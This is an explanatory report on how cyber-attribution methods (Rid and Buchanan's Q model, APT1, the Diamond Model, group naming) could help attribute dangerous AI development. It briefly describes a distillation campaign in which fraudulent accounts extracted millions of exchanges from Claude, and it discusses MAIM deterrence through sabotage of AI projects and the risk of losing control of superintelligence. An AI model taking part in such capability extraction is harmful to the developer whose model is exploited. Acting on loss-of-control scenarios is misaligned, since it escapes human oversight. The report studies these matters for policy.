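# Lessons from cyber attribution for attributing dangerous AI development

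## What has to be attributed, and why it matters

Attribution means judging, with a stated degree of confidence, who is responsible for an act or a project. Cyber attribution does this for computer intrusions and includes deciding whether to name the culprit publicly. Intelligence agencies, security companies and some academics have practised it since at least the 1990s. They have methods for interpreting technical traces, conventions for naming groups whose members are unidentified, and an established diplomatic practice in which several governments blame the same culprit on the same day.

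AI now raises the same question of responsibility. A government may want to know who is training a powerful model inside a data centre that its satellites have photographed, or who built a model released anonymously online. An AI company may want to know who controls the thousands of accounts that query its model around the clock. How much the cyber methods would help them depends on how intrusions are carried out and how AI models are built.

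### How a cyber operation works

In a cyber operation, an intruder uses computers to get into someone else's computers, usually to spy on, disrupt or damage them. It tends to begin with an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, or with a software flaw that the owner hasn't fixed. The intruder then installs malware (software written to do harm or to keep the way in open) and controls it from a server elsewhere on the internet. The intruder moves from that first machine to others until they reach a file they want to copy or a system they want to damage.

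All of this leaves traces, such as the malware, the server addresses and the hours when the operators were active. But it is much easier to link these traces to machines than to people. An intruder in one country can rent a server in another, pay with a stolen card and send the traffic through a hacked computer in a third without its owner's knowledge. An investigator who follows the trail to its last address has found a computer, but still has to show who was using it and on whose orders.

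### How developers make and release an AI model

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training software shows the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them.

The most expensive stage of development is usually pre-training, when developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run at or near the largest scale of its time is called a frontier training run. Some developers rent their chips instead of owning them, so the owner of the data centre may have no part in developing the model.

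Fine-tuning, which follows pre-training, is further training on a narrower set of examples and costs a small fraction as much. Anyone who has the weights can do it, including people unknown to the original developer. In distillation, which is also cheap, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading ones. Distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, but it can spread abilities quickly, even when the stronger model's weights are secret.

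Developers release models in two main ways. They can publish the weights for anyone to download, or they can keep the model closed, running it on their own servers and answering queries through a website or programming interface. The developer of a closed model can search its logs and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs, because the copies run on other people's machines. Misuse of open-weight models is therefore harder to prevent and trace, a finding of the safety report that IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights. Companies also use some models only internally, and outsiders know least about those.

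### A project, a release and an extraction campaign

Attribution in AI can mean identifying who is behind a project still under way, a model already released, or a campaign to extract another developer's capabilities. The evidence and the people who hold it differ in each case.

While an AI project is under way, outsiders have nothing released to test, so they have to rely on evidence from its chips, buildings, staff and electricity use, and on whatever spies learn. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American export controls bar from China. The official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected the company to remove technical signs of their use. According to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained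 AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official declined to say how the government had learned any of this.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had earlier relayed a similar account, from unnamed sources, of chips that passed inspection in data centres abroad before smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of these "phantom data centers". The public therefore had the names of a company, a type of chip and a region, but no way to check the link between them. This was a fairly easy case for an unfinished project. The model, DeepSeek-V4, was already in the final stages of development, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*,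 and its maker was a famous company that did not want to hide the model's existence.

A released model is more like captured malware, because anyone with access can probe it. On March 11, 2026, a free and capable model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Many users guessed that it was DeepSeek-V4. Its advertised size, about a trillion weights, and the amount of text it could handle at once both matched the rumours about DeepSeek-V4. When Reuters tested it, the chatbot described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave.

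The guess was wrong. A week later the electronics and car maker Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. One tester, Umur Ozkul, had already doubted the DeepSeek theory, citing differences in the model's architecture and its handling of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Another observer had leaned towards DeepSeek, arguing that a model's style of reasoning is hard to disguise. LexisNexis carries both opinions. A former DeepSeek researcher led Xiaomi's team, which may account for some of the resemblance. The mystery ended because Xiaomi chose to identify itself, which a developer with something to fear would not have done.

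An extraction campaign is the case most like an ordinary intrusion, because it has a victim with logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, so they depend on the company's description of them.

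Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Proof that a company's staff ran the accounts would not show which of its models, if any, were trained on the harvested answers, and proof that a released model imitates Claude would not show who collected the material. The official who spoke about Inner Mongolia combined two of the questions by adding that DeepSeek's new model had probably relied on distilling American ones, which is a second accusation that needs its own evidence.

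### No agreed meaning of "dangerous"

There is no agreed legal definition of dangerous AI development, so none of these cases was based on a law against it. The American official cited export controls. Anthropic cited its terms of service and regional restrictions, while calling distillation in general a legitimate and widely used method. In the Hunter Alpha case, no one identified a rule that had been broken.

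Destructive malware is much easier to recognize as wrongdoing than dangerous AI development is. A program that erases a hospital's disks has no innocent purpose, and breaking into the hospital's network is a crime almost everywhere. When the Stuxnet worm ruined centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, people argued over who had made it and whether the sabotage was justified, but few disputed that it was sabotage. (Espionage is less clear-cut, because states constantly spy on one another and international law does not plainly forbid it.) By contrast, respected companies train large models every month and proudly announce it, so anyone who accuses a developer of doing this dangerously must first define what counts as dangerous.

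Existing rules give little help with that decision. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI developers signed voluntary safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that set their own capability thresholds, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments never define general-purpose AI. The bans address how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

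The laws that cover the largest models also differ between jurisdictions. California's SB 53 attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues note that neither has a direct counterpart in the EU's regime.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a definition of dangerous AI development precise enough to enforce. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. It counts activities that substantially raise the risk of such a system as "dangerous AI activities", and ties the phrase to amounts of computation. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need advance reporting and approval. Unauthorised development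 over the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so motive would not have to be proved.

An investigator could work with that. But the draft itself says that the political will for it does not exist, and its thresholds are far from anything now in law. California's SB 53 treats a model as "frontier" starting at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. A run of 10^25 operations would exceed the treaty's limit tenfold and still be too small to count as frontier in California.

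Numbers are also only proxies for the danger people fear. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the looser its connection to the abstract risk that prompted it. A phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" describes the risk more directly but is very hard to measure.

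Diplomacy on these questions is at an early stage. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public campaign, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva to discuss approaches to managing the technology (UN News, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that participants in many of the 2025 security talks were still trying to agree on terminology. It also describes slow progress in the talks on autonomous weapons. After more than ten years, states were still arguing over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description, mainly because they disagreed about which of their own weapons a future instrument would cover.

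The gap matters for attribution because it lets an accused party deny that the act was wrong as well as deny committing it. In the part of its response to the Blackwell story that Deccan Herald printed, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" and to stretching the idea of national security, but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

### Deterrence and the proposal for mutual sabotage

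Prosecutors need attribution to identify a defendant, and defenders use it to work out what an intruder is likely to try next. States use it mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an act by attaching a penalty to it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out conditions for deterrence to work, including that the deterring state can detect a breach of its red line and that the other side believes that state is able and willing to respond.

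A country under nuclear attack knows exactly who is attacking it, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, count this among the things that hold nuclear deterrence together. When culprits can hope to stay anonymous, the threat of a penalty weakens in proportion to the fall in the chance of identification. Suppose a state would gain G from a forbidden project, would suffer a penalty C if others identified it, and puts the chance of identification at p. The threat deters the state only if p × C is greater than G. If the penalty is five times the gain, the state must put the chance of identification above one in five.

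False accusations also weaken the threat. If a state that obeys the rule still has a chance q of being blamed, obeying reduces its chance of blame by only p − q, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q) × C > G. If the penalty is still five times the gain and the guilty face a 50 percent chance of blame, deterrence holds when the innocent face a 10 percent chance but fails when they face a 35 percent chance. A state that wants to deter others therefore has to be good at clearing the innocent as well as catching the guilty, and others have to believe that it is.

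The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI development is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It considers the prospect of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every rival, perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons, and a state that lost control of it might bring disaster on everyone. The paper argues that rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project rather than wait for the result. On this argument, if each side expects sabotage, neither can count on finishing a dash for superintelligence, and both have reason to accept limits. The paper calls this condition Mutual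 Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's "mutual assured destruction".

MIRI lists the proposed responses in order of escalation: covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally broader hostilities that threaten assets unconnected with AI. The milder ones give the other side a chance to back down. The proposed trigger for a response is "destabilizing AI projects", and the proposal's clearest example is a large fleet of AI systems carrying out AI research with no humans involved. In a later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the necessary data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections and verified agreements, which would make them less dependent on spying over time.

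Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before a rival's project is complete, so it has to attribute the project rather than an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM does not depend on attribution, but they mean attribution of the sabotage. The risk that a data centre might mysteriously fail is a deterrent whether or not anyone can prove who made it fail. A saboteur at the bottom of the escalation ladder could perhaps act knowing only the project's location. To issue a warning, however, a state needs to know whom to warn, and to threaten a government's other assets it needs to know that the project belongs to that government or at least has its protection. Even if rivals can observe the work, a building full of rented chips may not reveal the tenant. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues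 that observing the work is itself harder than the proposal allows.

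## Technical, operational and strategic attribution

Working out who is behind an AI project is similar to tracing an attack from a hacked computer to the state that may be behind it. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide this work into three levels, which they call the Q model (the Q alludes to "questions"). They argue that attribution is a matter of degree, against the common view that it is a technical puzzle investigators either solve or fail to solve. An investigator can be almost sure of the answer on one level while still guessing on the next.

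### The three levels of the Q model

The technical level, which Rid and Buchanan also call tactical, concerns how the intrusion happened. Forensic specialists examine the malware, the servers, the attackers' working hours, language settings, and mistakes such as an old email address left in a file. Their specialities are narrow. With Stuxnet, for example, some companies studied how the worm spread while others studied what it did to the plant's control system.

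At the operational level, analysts try to establish what the whole operation was and what kind of actor could have run it. They combine the forensic findings with political context and other intelligence, and test competing explanations. Much of their reasoning is about the resources the operation required. Stuxnet's makers would have needed to test it on the type of centrifuge that Iran used, which is expensive and hard to obtain. The code does not reveal who owned such centrifuges, but the need for them rules out private hackers and most governments.

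At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders take over and ask who is responsible and why they acted. Rid and Buchanan want them to probe the work they receive by asking for more detail and other explanations, and to have a separate team repeat the investigation if the stakes are high enough. The analysts and leaders also have to decide how much to publish.

Attribution tends to become less certain from the technical level up to the strategic level because forensic evidence answers less of each question. A copy of the malware can show how it entered a network, but it rarely reveals a motive, and collecting more code doesn't help. Investigators need a wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call "aperture". In the Moonlight Maze case of the late 1990s, hackers broke into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions. Military investigators combined forensic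 data with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They could then attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few companies can gather such evidence, so Rid and Buchanan say states with strong intelligence agencies have the advantage at the higher levels.

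Attribution doesn't have to start at the technical level. A tip from a spy may prompt forensic specialists to look for an intrusion that nobody had noticed.

### Machine, operator and responsible party

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay by Lin, divides the subject differently. Lin imagines a Chinese citizen called George who attacks a Pentagon computer in San Francisco from a keyboard in Greece, routing the attack through an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. George belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a senior Russian intelligence officer.

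"Who did it?" then has three kinds of answer. The first is a machine, either the computer in Arkansas or the one in Greece. The second is the human operator, George. The third is the party ultimately responsible, which might be George alone, the crime group, Russia, China or Greece.

The two schemes only partly overlap. Rid and Buchanan divide up the work of an investigation, while Lin classifies its possible findings. The Q model has no separate level for the individual, who matters mainly as a link between a machine and an organisation. Lin has no separate category for the scale, staffing and preparation of the operation as a whole, which make up most of the Q model's operational level.

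The two accounts differ most at the strategic level. Rid and Buchanan consider strategic judgements uncertain because they depend on assumptions that the evidence can't fully support. Lin adds a difficulty that evidence can't remove. Even someone who knew every detail of George's life would need a rule about which of his connections makes a state responsible, and governments have not agreed on one. Lin borrows a scale of state involvement from the cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey. A state may prohibit hacking but be unable to stop it, or it may tolerate, encourage, direct or conduct it. Forensics can help to place a state on this scale, but can't determine how much involvement justifies blaming it.

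### APT1 and the 2014 indictment

*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, is a good case for both schemes because Mandiant published its evidence for each step. APT1 was the company's name for a group of hackers that had stolen data from at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006.

The technical evidence pointed to Shanghai. Over two years, Mandiant observed the hackers logging in to their intermediate servers 1,905 times. More than 97 percent of those logins came from Shanghai internet addresses and from machines set to simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China.

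On the operational level, Mandiant inferred the group's size from the scale of its thefts. The hackers kept their access to a victim's network for almost a year on average and stole from dozens of organisations at once. That would take at least dozens of operators, supported by linguists, malware authors and people who could judge which documents were worth stealing. Mandiant had never seen the group steal money or destroy property, which made ordinary criminals less likely culprits.

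Some of the operators were careless about their identities. One, who went by "UglyGorilla", registered an internet domain for the group in 2004. UglyGorilla had used the same email address that January to ask a professor on a Chinese military web forum whether China had "cyber troops". An account with the same nickname on a site for programmers gave the name Wang Dong. Mandiant was confident that these online personas belonged to real members of the group, but, as Lin notes, it was much less sure of their legal names. Security companies disagree about the value of such research. Rid and Buchanan found Kaspersky and FireEye more sceptical of it than some of their competitors.

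Mandiant attributed APT1 to an organisation by comparing the group with Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The unit had a twelve-storey building in Shanghai's Pudong district, the area that two of the hackers' four home networks served. It recruited people with English and computer-security skills, and 87 percent of the victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language. In an internal memo that Mandiant found online, staff of the state-owned China Telecom proposed giving the unit special access to cable channels for national defence. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was the unit because their profiles and locations matched. It had not traced the hacking to a desk inside the building, and it acknowledged one "unlikely" alternative, that a secret organisation of the same size and skills was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

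After that, the last step needed very little evidence, because states are responsible for their armed forces by international convention, so a finding against the unit was also a finding against China. Three years earlier, Mandiant had written that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved.

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014) identifies Wang as UglyGorilla and includes photographs of all five. It also includes technical evidence from a service that points domain names to internet addresses. The hackers' domains on that service typically became active when the Shanghai working day began and inactive at lunchtime, in the evening and at weekends. This pattern is good evidence that the hackers were salaried staff, but weaker evidence that they worked in Shanghai, because all of China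 keeps the same time, as do Singapore and Perth.

The prosecutors offered more evidence of motive than Mandiant did. One officer allegedly stole emails from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld about two weeks before an American trade ruling that affected its Chinese competitors. The same officer allegedly took emails from a steelworkers' union two days after it had urged Congress to put duties on Chinese imports. A state-owned Chinese company had also hired the unit to build a secret database of intelligence on the steel industry. This shows that the unit had commercial customers, though not that the company ordered any theft.

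As Rid and Buchanan observe, the prosecutors published fewer forensic details than Mandiant had, while implying that they could produce more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes the case as the first against a state actor for this type of hacking, and includes the standard reminder that an indictment is only an accusation. *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reported the same day that China had summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

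### Likelihood and confidence

Mandiant called the hackers "likely government-sponsored", and Lin describes its conclusion about Unit 61398 as one of high confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, while confidence depends on the quality of the basis for estimating that chance. After tossing a coin a thousand times, someone can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent.

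The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives a probability range for each term it uses for likelihood. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" means about 95 percent to just short of 100.

Confidence levels have no such numbers. In the American definitions that Lin quotes, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but lacks the quality or corroboration to warrant higher confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility. Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. A judgement can combine both scales, as when American analysts assessed "with low confidence that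 Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable nuclear material.

American agencies learned to separate likelihood from confidence partly through failure. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, and in 2004 Congress required evaluators to check how well analysts express their uncertainty. Under *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, analysts should now state how likely a development is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Private companies have followed, including the security company Sophos, whose *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the American definitions to the company's own attributions.

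Public claims about AI projects have been looser. An American official said that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, but gave outsiders no way to judge the basis for that claim.

### How much a clue is worth

Behind any such judgement is a question about each clue: how much more probable is it if one suspect is responsible than if another is? That number is the likelihood ratio. If a clue has an 80 percent chance of appearing when suspect A is responsible and a 20 percent chance when suspect B is, the ratio is 4. The rule for using it is

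posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds between the suspects before the clue and the posterior odds are those after it.

Suppose an investigator of APT1 first thinks an unknown Shanghai organisation is twice as likely to be responsible as Unit 61398, so the odds on the unit are 1 to 2. (All the numbers here are invented.) The unit recruits English speakers, so the investigator judges the choice of English-speaking victims to be four times as probable if the unit is responsible than if the other organisation is. This raises the odds to 4 to 2, a probability of 67 percent. Several of the group's accounts also shared the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant read as shorthand for the 2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section. The 2nd Bureau is Unit 61398. If the password is five times as probable if the unit is responsible, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or about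 91 percent.

By the same arithmetic, some impressive evidence contributes little to the final step. The Shanghai addresses and Chinese language settings count heavily against a culprit in, say, Brazil. But their ratio is about 1 when the choice is between Unit 61398 and a secret organisation outside its gates, because both would use Shanghai networks and simplified Chinese. A widely available hacking tool is nearly worthless as evidence for the same reason, whereas Mandiant treats a custom-made tool that nobody else uses as a much stronger indicator.

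An investigator may multiply the ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent, meaning that for a given culprit, seeing one clue doesn't change the chance of seeing another. Lin gives the example of several radars that each report a faint target in the same place. Any one of them could easily be wrong, but if they work independently, they are very unlikely to all be wrong. The addresses and the language settings are not independent. A foreign team that took the trouble to operate through Shanghai would surely have changed the language settings as well, so the settings do little to exclude forgery once the investigator has the addresses. The 1,905 logins are not 1,905 independent clues either. Mandiant replied to the suspicion of forgery that an impostor would have had to keep up the deception for years without a mistake.

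Rid and Buchanan distrust this sort of mathematics. They insist no routine can calculate an attribution, and warn that formulas may suggest a precision analysts don't have. The ratios are indeed usually guesses, but writing them down is still useful because it forces the investigator to name the alternative culprit and ask whether the clue would look any different if that culprit were guilty.

### The levels applied to AI

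For AI, the technical question is which model, weights, accounts or data centre the evidence points to. Someone studying an anonymous release would test which family of models it belongs to. An AI company investigating suspicious customers would link their accounts through payments, addresses and the timing of queries, much as Mandiant linked logins. Someone studying an unfinished project would identify the site and the chips. Each result is equivalent to Lin's machine and has the same limits, because the owner of a data centre may be as innocent as the woman in Arkansas.

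The operational question is which team did the work, for what purpose and with what resources. Considering the resources required greatly narrowed the list of suspects for Stuxnet, and it should narrow the list even further for a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. It barely narrows the list for fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights could be responsible.

The purpose of AI development is harder to establish than the purpose of an intrusion, where the choice of files shows what the intruder wanted. The chips and electricity for a large training run look much the same whether the developer is building an office assistant or a cyberweapon, so an investigator needs to know about the training data, the tests and the intended users. Heavy automated querying of a model is also ambiguous. It might come from a competitor collecting training material, a reseller or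 a research group running tests, and the content of the queries is the best evidence of which.

The Hunter Alpha affair shows the risk of going straight from technical clues to a culprit. The model described itself as Chinese, but that was about as likely from any other Chinese developer's model as from DeepSeek's, a likelihood ratio of about 1. The matching end date of the training data was a better clue, though competitors who build models at the same time may well end their training data in the same month. The familiar style of reasoning would be expected from DeepSeek, but also from Xiaomi's team, whose leader had worked at DeepSeek. The rule for updating odds also compares only the suspects on the list, so an investigator who weighed DeepSeek only against Alibaba might have reached high odds for DeepSeek without considering Xiaomi.

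Mandiant had great trouble linking a team of hackers to the organization it worked for. Linking an AI team to its company is often simple, because many AI researchers publish under their own names, rather than hiding behind nicknames as hackers do, and announce when they change employers.

### From a company to a state

Strategic attribution for AI means identifying which company or state directed, funded or tolerated the work. Healey's ladder of state responsibility applies well here. A government may ban a project but fail to stop it, or know about it and do nothing. It may also support the project with subsidies and cheap electricity, commission the model under contract, or train the model in its own laboratory.

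This step can be harder or easier than the one from a hacker to a state, depending on the hacker. An AI company is easier to link to a state than George is, because it has registered owners, an address and a government with authority over it. If it trains frontier models at home, that government can hardly claim not to know. Mandiant argued that a state which monitors internet use as closely as China does was very unlikely to have missed a hacking group in Shanghai, and a huge data centre is far easier to notice. An investigator can therefore quickly conclude that the government "tolerated" the development.

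A company's work is harder to attribute to a state than the work of a military unit such as Unit 61398. An army unit acts for the state by definition, but a company has customers and investors, and wants a powerful model whether or not any ministry has asked for one. Evidence of motive therefore loses most of its value. Mandiant's case was stronger because APT1 stole from industries that China's five-year plan had marked as strategic. An AI company's work would fit a national AI plan whether or not the state directed it, because such plans promote what companies already want to build. Subsidies and government contracts are also weak evidence, since a successful developer may well have both even if no official directed the project in dispute. Stronger evidence of state direction would be a contract that specifies this particular model, military staff on the team, or an official with the power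 to decide who receives the weights. Investigators would find those in documents and private conversations, so they would again need a wide range of sources and the help of intelligence agencies.

How much an accuser has to prove about a government's role depends on what the accuser wants. If it wants the government to halt a project, it only has to show that the government has the power to do so. If it wants to punish the government, it would want evidence that the government directed the project or carried it out, and there is a separate test for legal responsibility. RUSI, a British defence think tank, has proposed a middle course for cyber operations, in which the British government would publicly identify the actor responsible without asserting that a state was behind it. With AI, this would often mean naming the company without saying what its government had ordered.

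## Grouping activity and naming actors before they are identified

Most intrusion investigations start without a suspect. Mandiant watched APT1's logins for two years before it publicly connected the group with Unit 61398. Until analysts identify an actor, they still have to decide which intrusions belong together and what to call whoever is behind them. So they group events that share traces into activity clusters and give each cluster a provisional name.

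### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a common way to record the evidence. It breaks an intrusion into events, each a single step such as sending an infected email, and draws the four main features of an event as the corners of a diamond. The adversary is the person or organisation responsible, the capability is the tool or technique, the infrastructure is the servers, domains or email addresses that deliver it, and the victim is the target. Analysts give every entry its own confidence value and can leave corners blank.

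The adversary corner is usually blank at first. When analysts can fill it, they distinguish the operator who carries out the intrusion from the customer who benefits, because one customer may direct several teams that use different tools. They also have to be careful with the victim corner, because a hacked computer that is the victim in one event may be part of the attacker's infrastructure in the next.

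Analysts work from the corners they know towards the ones they don't, which is called pivoting. Suppose a shipping company finds malware on a laptop, and the malware contacts a certain server. Network records show a port authority's computers contacting the same server, and those computers have the same malware, which nobody has seen anywhere else. The two intrusions share a capability and infrastructure, and the victims are in the same line of business. An analyst would put the intrusions in one cluster even though the adversary corner is still blank for both.

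Caltagirone and colleagues give an example of a strict grouping rule. A chain of events qualifies only if it contains a particular three-step process, and two chains belong in the same group only if they also share an internet address and an identical malware file, with at least medium confidence. When they apply the rule to 17 events and chains, they get three groups and leave two events and one chain ungrouped, which is better than forcing them into a group.

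The usual mistake is to group intrusions because they share something widely used, such as a publicly available tool or a hosting company with thousands of customers. Once a cluster includes an unrelated intrusion, analysts also match new events against that intrusion's traces and so add more unrelated intrusions. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore want analysts to re-examine and redraw their clusters from time to time.

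Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, warns that pivoting (using evidence from one intrusion to find related activity) can mislead analysts when one group breaks in and another exploits the access. The overlaps analysts find are real, but the two groups may have done no more than trade with each other.

### From cluster to named group

Mandiant, now part of Google, labels a new cluster of activity "UNC", for "uncategorised", and adds a number. When Berninger described the system in *Going ATOMIC* (2019), the company had thousands of unattributed clusters and 50 named groups, with labels such as APT33, for "advanced persistent threat", or FIN7, for a financially motivated group.

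A cluster grows as analysts find more events with direct links to it. If they can prove a link to another cluster or a named group, they merge the two. Otherwise the cluster can "graduate" to a named group of its own, but only when analysts understand how it operates in each phase of an attack and have tied it to a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. They don't have to know which agency or people are involved.

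With thousands of clusters, analysts could easily overlook a match, so the company wrote software to suggest them. The software gives each trait a weight:

weight = frequency within the cluster × ln(number of clusters ÷ number of clusters with the trait)

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters. Spear-phishing (sending deceptive emails to chosen people) appears in 900 of them, and a custom malware family appears in four. The natural logarithms of 1,000/900 and 1,000/4 are about 0.1 and 5.5, so the malware counts roughly fifty times as much if both traits are equally frequent within the cluster.

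The analysts also felt that malware should matter more than, say, the victims' industries, but they had no objective way to decide how much more. So they cut well-known groups into thousands of artificial clusters and found the weights that best matched pieces of the same group. Berninger reports that the software helped to find or justify dozens of mergers within a few months. However, this method of setting weights treats the existing groups as correct, so it can't reveal that analysts drew one of them wrongly.

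*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) compared the recorded behaviour of known groups and found that 64 percent had no behaviour specific to them, even when the comparison included the software flaws each group had exploited and techniques from further reports.

Analysts can publish a suspected link between activity and a group without merging the two. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* describes three grades. "Mandiant Confirmed" means full confidence that activity belongs to a group, and "Mandiant Suspected" means moderate or high confidence. "Possible Association" means low confidence, for instance because there is only one overlap or the techniques are generic.

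Microsoft names groups after weather, with family names such as Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia and Tempest for financially motivated groups. It calls a new cluster "Storm" plus a number until it has high confidence about the cluster's origin or identity, then converts it to a named actor or merges it into an existing one. Some companies require a minimum amount of evidence even for a temporary label. Recorded Future's analysts must be able to fill at least two corners of the Diamond Model.

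### The SolarWinds merger and the Winnti confusion

In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into software updates from the American company SolarWinds and used them to enter government and corporate networks. Mandiant soon published technical details under the label UNC2452. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) explains that this label let Mandiant warn defenders without first identifying the hackers.

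In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to MITRE's *APT29*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups. Mandiant used the name APT29 for a group that others had already tied to the SVR, but still kept UNC2452 separate from that group.

In December 2021, Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues described two more of Mandiant's clusters, UNC3004 and UNC2652, in *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe*. Microsoft had already linked both to the SolarWinds hackers, whom it then called Nobelium. Jenkins and colleagues thought it plausible that both clusters and the SolarWinds hackers were one group, but didn't have enough evidence to say so with high confidence. Mandiant merged UNC2652 into APT29 in April 2022, and Jenkins and colleagues added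 a note in May that UNC2452 had been merged too.

Mandiant thus took about a year longer than two governments to reach the same answer. The delay probably did defenders little harm, since they already had the technical details. Mandiant insists on verifying links with its own data, and a government's statement that the SVR was responsible doesn't show which of a company's clusters belong to the SVR. Collier and Ronis make a related distinction between confidence and specificity. Analysts may be very sure that a Russian state sponsor is behind an operation but much less sure which Russian group carried it out.

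The history of the name "Winnti" shows the risk of grouping activity too freely. Gordon's *What even is Winnti?* traces the name to the security company Symantec, which gave it to a piece of malware. In 2013 another company, Kaspersky, gave the same name to a group that used the malware against video game companies. Other researchers then attributed more activity to the group because it involved similar malware, stolen certificates for signing software, or related domain registrations. But several Chinese groups shared malware and certificates, so these overlaps were weak evidence of a single actor.

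Microsoft tried to fix this by splitting the Winnti activity between two groups, which it named BARIUM and LEAD. BARIUM went after games and internet companies and often befriended its targets on social media. LEAD spied on manufacturers and drug companies, and tended to email its targets malware or guess their passwords. The split was sensible because the groups differed in both victims and methods. But a few months later, the security company Trend Micro treated the activity as one group again. By the time Gordon wrote, Winnti was linked to at least 15 other names, and he recommended dropping the name.

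### Why one group has so many names

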